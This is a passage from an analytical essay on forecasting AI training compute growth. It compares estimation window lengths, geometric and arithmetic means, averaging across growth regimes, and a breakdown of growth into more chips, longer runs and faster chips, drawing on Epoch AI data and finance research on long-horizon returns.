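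The 6x figure is also less certain than the 2.5x. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the documentation of its chip database, the estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers. Most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size at one end of the period would change 6x, measured over a single year, to 4x or 9x, but would change 2.5x a year, measured over nearly three years, only to 2.2x or 2.9x.

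If chip sales slow, training compute may not slow as much. Companies also use chips to serve users and run experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used just 20 to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Their training runs can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for some time by taking a larger share of it.

### How far back the window should reach

Even after a real break, the best window need not start at the break, because older years still help average out the shocks.

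Suppose the log growth rate changed by d exactly k years ago, and the window covers m years, with m at least k. Under a random walk with drift, the estimate is the average of m yearly log growth rates. Of these, m − k come from before the break, and each of them is off by d on average. The estimate is therefore off by d(m − k)/m. Adding the square of this bias to the variance, which is s²/m as before, gives the mean squared error of the growth rate:

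s²/m + d² × ((m − k)/m)²

The values s = 0.8, k = 6 and d = 0.5 roughly match the frontier as Epoch AI described it in 2024. The break was then a little over six years old. Compute grew 6.9x a year up to mid-2020 and 4.2x a year after 2018, a difference of 0.5 in the log growth rate, or a factor of about 1.65. Since those two periods overlap, the true change may have been larger.

| Window | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error | Typical error in the yearly growth factor |
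|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 | 1.76 times |
| 4 years | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 | 1.49 times |
| 6 years | 0.107 | 0 | 0.107 | 1.39 times |
| 7 years | 0.091 | 0.005 | 0.097 | 1.36 times |
| 8 years | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 1.36 times |
| 10 years | 0.064 | 0.040 | 0.104 | 1.38 times |
| 14 years | 0.046 | 0.082 | 0.127 | 1.43 times |

The best window is seven to eight years, slightly longer than the time since the break. The first year from before the break makes up only a seventh of the average, so it adds little bias, and even less to the mean squared error, where the bias is squared. Including more of these years increases the bias further and reduces the variance by less each time, until the increase in squared bias exceeds the reduction in variance.

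Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives the exact optimum:

m = k / (1 − s²/(2d²k))

For the values above, this is 7.6 years. If the change is the same but the break was only two years ago, it is 5.6 years, because two years of data are so noisy that adding even strongly biased data helps. If the break was nine years ago, about as long ago as the 2018 slowdown, it is 10.5 years.

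If s² is at least 2d²k, the formula has no solution. The error keeps falling as the window grows, so dropping old data never helps. With a break six years ago and s = 0.8, this happens if the growth factor changed by less than about 1.26-fold. A slowdown from 5x to 4x is a 1.25-fold change, which is too small to justify a shorter window.

The standard treatment of this problem in econometrics is Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*. They showed that, in regression models, including data from before a break can reduce the forecast error even though it introduces bias. When the date and size of a break are unknown, they suggest, among other options, combining forecasts from windows of different lengths.

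That suggestion suits training compute, since any window from six to ten years gives a typical error close to the minimum here. Very short windows do much worse. The two-year window contains no data from before the break, but its typical error is larger than that of the fourteen-year window, where more than half the years are from before the break. Over a five-year forecast, the error in the rate alone typically makes the result too high or too low by a factor of 17 with two years of data, 6 with fourteen and less than 5 with eight.

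If compute varies around a trend with a standard deviation of 0.8, and there is one model a year, a log-linear fit to the six years since the break estimates the growth rate with a standard error of 0.15. If compute instead follows a random walk, the average growth rate over those years has a standard error of 0.33. The best window is seven years under the first assumption.

The calculation therefore supports dropping data from well before a large break, but it doesn't support extrapolating from only the last two or three years. A forecaster who picks a break because it stood out in the data will tend to overestimate d and so cut the window too short.

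### How the choice of endpoint changes the rate

Three well-known models illustrate the weakness of short windows. GPT-3 (May 2020) used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, GPT-4 (March 2023) about 2 × 10²⁵, and Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5 × 10²⁶.

| Start | End | Years | Increase | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | GPT-4 | 2.8 | 67-fold | 4.5x |
| GPT-4 | Grok 4 | 2.3 | 25-fold | 4.0x |
| GPT-3 | Grok 4 | 5.1 | 1,670-fold | 4.3x |
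| GPT-4 | December 2026, no larger run counted | 3.7 | 25-fold | 2.4x |
| GPT-3 | December 2026, no larger run counted | 6.5 | 1,670-fold | 3.1x |

Growth looks nearly constant when measured from one model to the next. But moving the end of the window to December 2026, with the same compute estimates, lowers the annual growth rate since GPT-4 from 4.0x to 2.4x. The rate since GPT-3 falls less, from 4.3x to 3.1x.

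The last two rows depend on Grok 4 still holding the record, as it did in Epoch AI's summary from mid-2026. In November 2026, Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, still listed a publicly announced run above 10²⁷ FLOP as something to watch for. Neither source rules out a larger, undisclosed run. A run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, about seven times Grok 4's compute, would have kept growth since GPT-4 at 4x a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP by then would have put growth at 2.8x a year.

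Both ways of ending the window are biased. Measuring up to a record-setting model ends the window just after a jump, which makes growth look fast. Measuring up to today includes the wait for the next jump but not the jump. Each of these three models came more than two years before the next, so the 17 months since Grok 4 are not unusually long by that standard. That gap looks somewhat longer if we also count other large models, such as Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI puts at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023.

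The estimate of Grok 4's training compute matters as much as the date. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but calls them dubious and cites other estimates closer to 10²⁶. Growth from GPT-4 to the release of Grok 4 would be 2.0x a year if Grok 4 used 10²⁶ FLOP and 5.4x if it used 10²⁷. Measured from GPT-3 instead, growth would be 3.1x or 4.9x a year.

Grok 4 allows a small test of the 2018 break, because Epoch AI fitted its trends to data that ended in May 2024. Extrapolating from GPT-4 to July 2025 gives 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the recent frontier rate of 4.2x a year, and 9.6 × 10²⁶ at the whole-period rate of 5.3x. The first is much closer to the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. This favours the recent rate, but Grok 4 is a single model, and the uncertainty in its compute is larger than the difference between the two forecasts.

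### The newest years are the worst measured

A recent window gives the most weight to the years with the poorest data. For 2026, for example, Costa's sample had no compute estimates for closed models. Costa warns against treating the missing values as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the type of access and the date.

If the largest runs have no published estimates, measured growth will be too low, especially over a short window. Suppose the true frontier at the end of the window is four times the largest published estimate. True growth of 4x a year would then be measured as 2x a year over two years, or 3.5x over ten. An apparent slowdown in 2026 may therefore be partly due to reduced disclosure. Ending the window in mid-2025 avoids some of this bias but misses any real change since then.

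Developers have also changed how they use compute, which makes the trend harder to extrapolate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that summer, and Epoch AI's estimates, as Transformer reports them, imply that GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Continuing the earlier GPT trend would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI instead relied more on post-training, which improves a model's reasoning and other skills, because it could get large gains there at lower cost.

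A series of flagship GPT models shows a fall in 2025, while a series of the largest models keeps GPT-4.5 and shows no fall. The comparison is also less clear because the compute used for post-training was becoming comparable to that used for pretraining. GPT-5 probably used less total compute than GPT-4.5 as well, but pretraining figures alone cannot establish that.

Whether the episode calls for a new growth rate depends on how long it lasts. Researchers at Epoch AI considered it a pause, caused partly by a shortage of chips for much larger runs, and expected OpenAI's next generation of models to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst there, did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. If they are right, a window that ends during the pause will give too low a growth rate.

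Some forecasters might prefer recent data for the opposite reason, because they believe compute growth has sped up. Revenue, which helps pay for compute, has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic 10x, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose, even without a change in either company's rate. Total compute could accelerate in the same way, but only until the faster-growing company made up most of the total.

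Faster progress in AI capabilities is not good evidence of faster compute growth either. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of progress at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier pace since October 2025 on an index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", and attributed most of the speed-up as of October 2026 to the use of AI in research.

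Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to verify. The assessment also covers only one company. It removes one argument for raising the growth rate in a compute forecast, but it does not show what rate to use instead, because Anthropic's training compute could have kept growing at its old pace or slowed down.

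## Geometric or arithmetic mean

Two forecasters who use the same averaging window can still disagree about which mean to compound. There is little room for disagreement about past growth, because only the geometric mean reproduces it. But a forecast has to cover many possible outcomes, and the two means correspond to different features of their distribution.

Suppose training compute is equally likely to grow 2x or 8x in any year, regardless of the year before. The geometric mean of the two factors is 4x and the arithmetic mean is 5x. After two years, the four equally likely results are 4x, 16x, 16x and 64x growth. Their median is 16x (4 × 4) and their average is 25x (5 × 5). Compounding the geometric mean therefore gives the median outcome, while compounding the arithmetic mean gives the expected value.

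### Median and expected growth

Write μ for the underlying log growth rate, s for the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and H for the forecast horizon in years. If each year's log growth is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the total over H years is also normal, with mean μH and variance s²H. A normal distribution is symmetric, so half of the outcomes lie above μH. Converting logarithms back into growth factors keeps the outcomes in the same order, which means that

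median growth = exp(μH)

The conversion does change the average, because it stretches high outcomes more than low ones. For a normal variable x with mean m and variance v, the expected value of eˣ is the integral of eˣ times the normal density. The exponent inside that integral is

x − (x − m)²/2v = m + v/2 − (x − m − v)²/2v

The last term belongs to another normal density, centred on m + v, and the area under it is 1. Only exp(m + v/2) remains. Putting in μH for m and s²H for v gives

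expected growth = exp((μ + s²/2)H)

The true arithmetic mean of the growth factor for a single year is exp(μ + s²/2). The expected growth over H years is that mean raised to the power H.

This example uses μ = 1.45, or 4.3x a year, which is about how fast compute grew from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It keeps the illustrative s of 0.8.

| Horizon | Median growth | Expected growth | Expected ÷ median | Chance of reaching the expected value |
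|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.3-fold | 5.9-fold | 1.4 | 34% |
| 2 years | 18-fold | 34-fold | 1.9 | 29% |
| 5 years | 1,400-fold | 7,000-fold | 5.0 | 19% |
| 10 years | 2.0 million-fold | 49 million-fold | 25 | 10% |

The ratio between the two forecasts is exp(s²H/2), so it depends on volatility and the horizon but not on how fast compute grows. American stocks fit the formula well. *Geometric or Arithmetic Mean* (Jacquier, Kane and Marcus, 2002) reports that the S&P 500 had a geometric average return of 10.51% a year over 1926–2001 and an arithmetic average of 12.49%, both continuously compounded. Half the variance of the yearly returns is 2.06 points, close to the 1.98-point difference between the averages. With s = 0.8, half the variance is 0.32, about fifteen times as much, so the choice of mean affects compute forecasts within a few years as much as it affects stock forecasts over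 decades.

### The arguments for each

A simple justification for the arithmetic mean is that, when yearly growth factors are independent, the expected value of their product is the product of their expected values, whatever their distribution. Anyone whose costs or benefits are proportional to compute, such as a supplier paid a fixed amount per FLOP, has good reason to care about the expected value, which accounts for the small chance of a very large outcome.

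The arithmetic mean also suits forecasts of total compute across many developers. Lozada (2024) observes in *Passive Investing Beats Active Because Volatility Drags Down Terminal Wealth's Median* that, before fees, a typical actively managed fund earns the median return while a passive fund earns the mean. Similarly, if each of a thousand AI developers independently grew its compute 2x or 8x each year, the typical developer's compute would grow about 4x a year, but their combined compute would grow close to 5x, because the lucky ones would make up more and more of the total. The argument is weaker for real developers, who buy from the same chip makers and depend on the same investors, so their shocks only partly cancel out. It is also weaker for a forecast of the largest training run, which concerns a few developers at most.

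However, the expected value can be a poor guide to what will happen. In the worked example, only 19% of outcomes reach the expected value after five years, and they contribute 81% of it. Hughson, Stutzer and Yung (2006), in *The Misuse of Expected Returns*, make this their main objection to compounding the arithmetic mean. They show that the chance of reaching the expected value tends to zero as the horizon grows. In their simulations of large-company stocks, it falls to about 30% after 30 years. To estimate a typical outcome, they recommend averaging the past log returns and compounding the result, which is equivalent to compounding the geometric mean.

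The skew does not depend on the details of yearly growth. Total log growth is the sum of each year's log growth, and sums of many independent amounts tend toward a normal distribution, so long-run growth tends toward a lognormal one, as the textbook chapter *Multi-period Returns* explains. *Long-Horizon Stock Returns Are Positively Skewed* adds that the strength of the skew depends mainly on volatility, and that asymmetry within single periods makes no qualitative difference. But a five-year total has only five terms, and the extremes of the distribution are the last part to approach a normal shape. Most of the expected value comes from those extremes, so the median is safer in this respect.

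One way to choose between the two means is to consider how forecast errors will be penalized. Kan and Zhou (2009), in *What Will the Likely Range of My Wealth Be?*, point out that the mean outcome is the best forecast if the penalty is the squared error, and the median outcome is best if it is the absolute error. The median is best in the second case because raising a forecast slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and further from every outcome below it, so the average error stops falling when half of the probability lies on each side.

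People usually discuss training compute in orders of magnitude, and Farmer and Lafond also measured the errors of their technology forecasts in logarithms. On that scale, a forecast ten times too high is as bad as one ten times too low. The best forecast is then μH whether the penalty is squared or absolute, because the distribution of log growth is symmetric. If errors are measured in FLOP instead, and the true value is 10²⁸, a tenfold overestimate is off by 9 × 10²⁸ and a tenfold underestimate by only 9 × 10²⁷. There seems to be little reason to score compute forecasts that way.

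### When the growth rate is an estimate

So far we have treated μ as known. In practice, a forecaster estimates it from a window of T years, and under a random walk the estimate μ̂ has a standard error of s/√T. This error considerably changes how the two means compare.

Blume (1974), in *Unbiased Estimators of Long-Run Expected Rates of Return*, showed that arithmetic and geometric sample means both give biased estimates of long-run expected returns. He developed four unbiased estimators and noted that his formulas also apply to other compound growth processes, which would include training compute. Blume assumed that returns are normally distributed, so he could not obtain exact formulas for the bias. Jacquier and colleagues obtained them by assuming instead that log returns are normal.

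The bias arises because equal errors above and below the true rate in μ̂ have unequal effects on the forecast. If the true rate is 1.45 and a six-year window gives an estimate one standard error (0.33) too high, a five-year forecast is 5.1 times too high. An estimate one standard error too low makes the forecast 5.1 times too low. The overestimate is much larger in absolute terms, so the errors do not cancel when forecasts are averaged over many possible histories.

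The same formula as before gives the size of the effect. Since μ̂ is normal with mean μ and variance s²/T, μ̂H is normal with mean μH and variance s²H²/T. The average forecast from compounding the estimated arithmetic mean is therefore

exp((μ + s²/2)H) × exp(s²H²/2T)

The first factor is the true expected growth and the second is the bias. Lowering the yearly log rate by s²H/2T cancels the bias exactly, which leaves

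unbiased log rate = μ̂ + (s²/2)(1 − H/T)

This is a weighted average of the two log rates, with weight H/T on the geometric rate, μ̂, and 1 − H/T on the arithmetic rate, μ̂ + s²/2.

For a six-year window and a five-year horizon, with μ̂ = 1.45 and s = 0.8, the results are:

| Method | Log growth rate | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.45 | 4.3x | 1,400-fold |
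| Arithmetic mean | 1.77 | 5.9x | 7,000-fold |
| Unbiased correction | 1.50 | 4.5x | 1,800-fold |

The correction removes most of the difference between the two means. Compounding the arithmetic mean overstates expected growth by a factor of 3.8 on average, while compounding the geometric mean understates it by 23%. Even a forecaster who wants the expected value therefore does better with the geometric mean in this example. The arithmetic mean's bias is also larger here than in the usual stock-market problem. Jacquier and colleagues put the stock-market bias at a factor of 1.5 for a 40-year forecast from 76 years of data with a yearly standard deviation of 20%.

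Their results explain a long-running split in finance. Jacquier (2013), in *Estimation of Long-Term Expected Returns and Asset Allocation*, says that academics favour the arithmetic average and practitioners lean toward the geometric one. The arithmetic average is right when the window is very long compared with the horizon, because H/T is then close to zero, and the geometric average is right when the two are equal. With 76 years of returns, for example, the unbiased forecast for the next 76 years repeats past growth, whereas compounding the arithmetic mean would predict more growth than the data contain.

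When the horizon is longer than the window, the unbiased rate falls below both means. Jacquier and colleagues give the example of an emerging-markets index with 13.6 years of data. Over 40 years, a dollar grows to $85.70 at the arithmetic mean and $26.60 at the geometric mean, but the unbiased forecast is $2.70.

The choice of mean thus depends on the window. In the next table, the measured rate stays at 1.45 and the horizon at five years, and only the length of the window varies.

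| Window | Unbiased log rate | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.97 | 2.6x | 130-fold |
| 6 years | 1.50 | 4.5x | 1,800-fold |
| 14 years | 1.66 | 5.2x | 3,900-fold |
| Unlimited | 1.77 | 5.9x | 7,000-fold |

The first row is strange, since a forecaster who has measured 4.3x a year over two years is supposed to forecast 2.6x just because the window is short. Nothing in the data suggests that the true rate is lower than the measured one. An unbiased method lowers the forecast in every history to offset the few in which lucky years produce an enormous overestimate. The unbiased forecast is below the true expected value in 79% of histories with a six-year window and in 92% with a two-year window.

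In a companion paper, *Optimal Estimation of the Risk Premium for the Long Run*, Jacquier, Kane and Marcus (2002) accept that unbiasedness is not a goal in itself and look for the estimate of expected growth with the smallest mean squared error. This estimate uses 1 − 3H/T where the unbiased one uses 1 − H/T. The geometric mean minimizes the mean squared error when the horizon is a third of the window. For long stock-market horizons, it also has a smaller error than the unbiased estimate, whose high variance outweighs its lack of bias.

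For compute, the rule of 1 − 3H/T gives very low forecasts. It cuts the forecast in the worked example to 130-fold growth over five years. With a two-year window, the log rate would be −0.63, so a forecaster who had measured growth of 4.3x a year would predict that training compute will nearly halve every year. The algebra is correct, but squared error in plain units penalizes large overestimates so heavily that it favors low forecasts almost regardless of the data. Jacquier and colleagues chose squared error as a natural default for problems without their own measure of error, but compute forecasts already have one, which is error in orders of magnitude.

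The usual estimate of the median is also biased, which supporters of the geometric mean sometimes overlook. Kan and Zhou show that exp(μ̂H) overstates the true median by the same factor, exp(s²H²/2T), on average. For a dollar invested in American stocks for 30 years, with returns estimated from 38 years of monthly data, the usual method gives a median value of $23.39 and their unbiased method gives $17.84. For Italian stocks, which were more volatile, the usual estimate is twice the unbiased one. In the worked example for compute, removing this bias would lower the median forecast from 1,400-fold to about 370-fold.

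A compute forecaster can reasonably skip this correction. μ̂ is as likely to be too high as too low, so exp(μ̂H) is as likely to be above the true median as below it, and its logarithm is unbiased. The correction matters only to someone who averages errors in FLOP rather than log FLOP.

The arithmetic mean requires an estimate of the variance, s², and the geometric mean does not, which Jacquier counts as an advantage of the geometric mean. If s were 0.5 instead of 0.8, expected growth over five years would be 2,600-fold, and if it were 1.1, 29,000-fold. The median would be 1,400-fold in every case. Over the same range of s, the unbiased correction for a six-year window varies only from 1,600-fold to 2,300-fold, because five-sixths of its weight is on the geometric mean.

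### Four averages of two regimes

The disagreement takes a different form when the forecaster expects growth to change. Sevilla and colleagues found doubling times of roughly 6 months in the deep learning era and 20 months before it. A forecaster who expects the next ten years to be an equal mix of the two could calculate a single average rate in at least four ways.

| What the forecaster averages | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
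|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling times (arithmetic mean) | 13.0 months | 1.90x | 600-fold |
| Log growth rates (geometric mean) | 11.0 months | 2.14x | 2,000-fold |
| Log growth rates (arithmetic mean) | 9.2 months | 2.46x | 8,192-fold |
| Growth factors (arithmetic mean) | 8.2 months | 2.76x | 25,000-fold |

The results differ by a factor of more than 40, although all four calculations use the same two numbers and give them equal weight.

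If compute spends five years doubling every six months and five years doubling every 20 months, it grows exactly 8,192-fold. The faster regime contributes 10 doublings and the slower one 3, for a total of 13, and 2¹³ = 8,192. The order of the regimes doesn't matter, nor does switching back and forth between them, as long as each gets five years in total.

The arithmetic mean of the log growth rates, 1.3 doublings a year, gives this result. This equals the geometric mean of the growth factors, √(4 × 1.52) = 2.46x a year. The phrase "the geometric mean of the growth rates" is ambiguous because it can mean the geometric mean of the growth factors, which gives 8,192-fold growth, or of the log growth rates, which gives 2,000-fold growth.

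Averaging doubling times gives equal weight to each doubling instead of each year. It is exact if compute doubles as many times in the slow regime as in the fast one, but the slow regime then takes up 7.7 of the ten years. The arithmetic mean of the growth factors gives the expected growth if each year's regime is chosen independently at random. Median growth in that case is still 8,192-fold, so this is the same difference between median and expected value described earlier.

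The geometric mean of the log growth rates is harder to defend. It matches a decade with about 3.5 fast years and 6.5 slow ones, which is not an equal mixture by any obvious standard. Its one advantage is that the geometric mean of the doubling times, √(6 × 20) = 11.0 months, gives the same forecast, so the forecaster need not choose between averaging rates and averaging doubling times. But it fails if one regime has a log growth rate of zero. The geometric mean is then zero too, and the forecast is no growth over the whole decade, even though the fast regime lasts for half of it.

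### The average in the 2022 projection

The 2022 projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla for Epoch AI used this last kind of average. They expected the six-month doubling time to give way eventually to the 20-month one, which is roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-standing trend of exponential improvement in computer chips. They wrote compute as C(t) = C(0) × exp(gt), where g is the log growth rate, and then replaced g with a blend of the two regimes:

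g* = g_DL^w(t) × g_M^(1 − w(t))

g_DL is the log growth rate of the deep learning era, g_M is the one associated with Moore's law, and w(t) is a weight that starts at 1 in 2022 and falls toward 0:

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2(R − 2022)²))

R is the reversion date, when growth is supposed to be about halfway between the regimes. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla treated R as uncertain, giving 75% of the weight to a scenario in which fast growth lasts about 8 more years, 20% to one in which it lasts 12 and 5% to one in which it lasts 18.

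g* is a weighted geometric mean of the log growth rates g_DL and g_M. A weighted geometric mean of the growth factors would be exp(w × g_DL + (1 − w) × g_M), which averages the log rates arithmetically. Averaging the log rates geometrically instead lowers projected growth on every date when both regimes have some weight.

At the reversion date, for example, the formula gives the fast regime a weight of e^(−1/2), or 0.61. (The accompanying text gives the weight as one half, but the printed formula doesn't reach that value until 2031 if R is 2030.) With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, the projection's average at the reversion date is 2.4x a year, while the geometric mean of the growth factors is 2.7x.

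If R is 2030 and growth adds up year by year, projected compute is 1.7 times lower in 2030 than it would be with the geometric mean of the growth factors, and 4.6 times lower in 2040. The 2040 difference is about two-thirds of an order of magnitude. That is not negligible, but uncertainty about the growth rates and the reversion date matters far more than the averaging formula, since the projection's own range for 2040 runs from 10²⁹·³ to 10³⁴·⁷ FLOP.

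Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla justified the shape of the weight function but gave no reason for averaging the log rates geometrically. They also used a geometric mean to set g_M, combining their estimate of growth before deep learning with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time. Those two rates were close, so the type of mean made little difference there.

The projection accounted for uncertainty about the reversion date by drawing a separate date for each of 10,000 simulated paths. It kept each date fixed for the whole path and reported the median across paths at each point in time. This was better than averaging the possible dates and calculating a single path, which would have lost the spread of outcomes.

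### Not knowing which rate will last

A forecaster who gives two regimes equal weight could be making either of two very different forecasts: that each will last for half of the decade, or that one of them will last for the whole decade, with a 50% chance for each.

In the second case, compute grows either 2²⁰-fold, about a million, or 2⁶-fold, which is 64. Expected growth is the arithmetic mean of the two, about 524,000-fold, and nearly all of it comes from the fast regime. This is 64 times the 8,192-fold growth from five years in each regime. The median isn't useful here because the probability is split evenly between 64 and a million. The geometric mean of the two outcomes is 8,192, but growth of that size cannot occur in this case.

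No single average of the two rates gives the right expected value at every horizon. The constant rate that would produce the same expected growth rises as the horizon gets longer:

| Horizon | Fast regime | Slow regime | Expected growth | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.76x a year |
| 2 years | 16-fold | 2.3-fold | 9.1-fold | 3.02x a year |
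| 5 years | 1,024-fold | 8-fold | 516-fold | 3.49x a year |
| 10 years | 1.05 million-fold | 64-fold | 524,000-fold | 3.73x a year |
| 20 years | 1.1 trillion-fold | 4,096-fold | 550 billion-fold | 3.86x a year |

Over one year, the expected value reflects both regimes. If the same regime persists, the fast one makes up almost the entire average over long horizons, and the equivalent rate approaches 4x a year even though the chance of the fast regime stays at 50%. If the regime is instead drawn at random each year, the equivalent rate is 2.76x a year at every horizon, because fast and slow years partly cancel out, whereas an error about a persistent rate never does.

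This applies to any forecast that uses an estimated growth rate, since the true rate could stay somewhat above or below the estimate. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, find that this uncertainty helps make stocks more volatile over long horizons than over short ones from an investor's point of view, even with two centuries of data, a far longer record than exists for frontier training compute.

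Uncertainty about μ lowers the forecast in the unbiased correction but raises expected growth here, because the two calculations average over different things. The correction holds the true rate fixed and averages over the estimates that other histories might have produced. A forecaster wants to know what to expect given the history that happened, so the calculation here holds the estimate fixed and averages over the true rates compatible with it.

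Jacquier and colleagues do the second calculation as well, for investors. Without any prior information, they treat the true rate as normally distributed around the estimate with variance s²/T. Applied to compute, this gives expected growth of

exp((μ̂ + s²/2)H) × exp(s²H²/2T)

The factor that was a bias before now belongs in the answer. In the worked example, it raises expected growth from 7,000-fold to 26,000-fold, while the median stays at 1,400-fold. The same six years of data therefore give an "expected" growth over five years of either 1,800-fold or 26,000-fold, depending on what the forecaster averages over.

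The second interpretation is closer to what most people want from a forecast, but the 26,000-fold figure is unreliable because it includes some probability of extremely high growth rates, such as 20x a year for five years, which budgets and chip supply would rule out. A sensible upper limit on growth would reduce the expected value by an amount that depends heavily on the limit, but it would barely change the median. Expected growth in training compute therefore depends mainly on the forecaster's beliefs about extreme outcomes, and anyone who publishes it should state those beliefs.

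Decisions also need to account for the range of possible outcomes, not just expected growth. Jacquier and colleagues analyse an investment problem in which uncertainty about the mean return raises expected wealth. They conclude that most risk-averse investors should still put less money into stocks the longer their horizon, because the same uncertainty widens the range of bad outcomes.

### Forecasting when compute crosses a threshold

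Many forecasts of training compute predict a date, such as the year a model will first exceed some number of FLOP. For these forecasts, the geometric mean is the natural choice if the growth rate is known. If log compute follows a random walk with drift μ per year, compute takes about ln K / μ years on average to grow K-fold. With μ = 1.45, a 1,000-fold increase takes about 4.8 years.

If we compound the arithmetic mean, expected compute reaches 1,000 times today's level in 3.9 years, but the chance that actual compute has grown that much by then is only about 21%. Dates derived from the arithmetic mean will therefore usually be too early.

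If the growth rate is unknown but will persist, the expected date of reaching a given level of compute depends on the mean doubling time, the average that looked worst in the ten-year comparison. A 1,024-fold increase is ten doublings, which take 5 years in the fast regime and 16.7 years in the slow one. The average is 10.8 years, or ten times the mean doubling time of 13 months. But expected compute passes 1,024 times its starting level after only 5.5 years. The same beliefs thus give dates more than five years apart, depending on whether the forecaster averages the amount of compute or the time needed to reach it.

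For a rule that applies above a fixed number of FLOP, the most useful answer is usually the probability of having crossed it by a given date. Kan and Zhou give the formula for a known rate. The probability that growth over H years is at least K-fold is

1 − Φ((ln K − μH) / (s√H))

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. To allow for error in the estimated rate, the forecaster replaces s√H with s√(H + H²/T), which is the forecast error from Farmer and Lafond's formula. The arithmetic mean does not appear in either version. For a 1,000-fold increase, the worked example gives:

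| Years from now | Probability if the rate is known | Probability if the rate comes from a six-year window |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 56% |
| 8 | 98% | 91% |

Uncertainty about the growth rate barely changes the probability near the median date. It roughly doubles the chance that compute crosses the threshold within three years. The chance that compute is still below the threshold after eight years rises from 2% to 9%.

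## The case for projecting the causes of growth instead of an average

Some forecasters reject every average of past growth, because part of that growth came from sources that will run out. Developers can lengthen training runs only up to a point, and they can't spend more than investors will give them. If such a source was still contributing last year, even a short window that ends now includes it. The alternative is to split growth into its causes and project each one separately.

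### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the length of the run and the utilisation. Epoch AI fitted a log-linear trend to each of the first three factors for frontier models released since 2018.

| Cause | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log growth rate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.52 | 41% |
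| Longer runs | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.43 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.34 | 27% |

Percentage increases are no use for dividing up the total, because growth factors multiply. Increases of 69%, 53% and 41% add up to 163%, but together they raise compute by 265%. Log growth rates do add, so the share of each cause is its log rate divided by the sum of all three, 1.29. (The shares in the table add up to 101% because of rounding.)

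The three factors multiply to 3.6x a year, whereas training compute grew 4.2x. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since some models lack an estimate for one or more of the factors. Among models with estimates for all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilisation rose about 1.1x a year in the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the total growth, but Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small.

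If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, compute growth falls from 4.2x to about 2.7x a year (4.17 / 1.53). Multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in their speed gives a slightly lower figure, 2.4x. Over five years, compute would grow about 150-fold at the first rate or 77-fold at the second, compared with 1,260-fold at the old rate. As a rough check, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers, which depends on their chips but not on the length of training runs, doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year.

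### How long a training run can last

Epoch AI expects economic incentives to stop training runs from getting longer. In *The longest training run* (2022), it considers a developer who wants to finish a model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time to train but gives access to better hardware and algorithms, so a run that goes on too long will lose to a competitor's run that started later.

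Suppose the run starts at time S and must end at time T, and the compute that a dollar buys per unit of time grows as exp(gS). The total per dollar is then

(T − S) × exp(gS)

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a critique of the model, gives the solution. The derivative with respect to S is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is 1/g, where g is the log growth rate of whatever improves while the developer waits.

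With hardware improving at a log rate of 0.281 a year, the limit on run length was about 3.55 years. Including better algorithms cut it to 1.22 years, which *The longest training run* gave as its main result of 14 to 15 months. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35x a year. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The update left out rising budgets because developers can now add newly bought chips in the middle of a run. Including rising budgets would shorten the limit further.

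Among 38 frontier language models released after 2020, training time grew 1.4x a year. On that trend, runs would reach the limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Runs would already last about seven months in November 2026, so lengthening them further could add only about another 20% to training compute.

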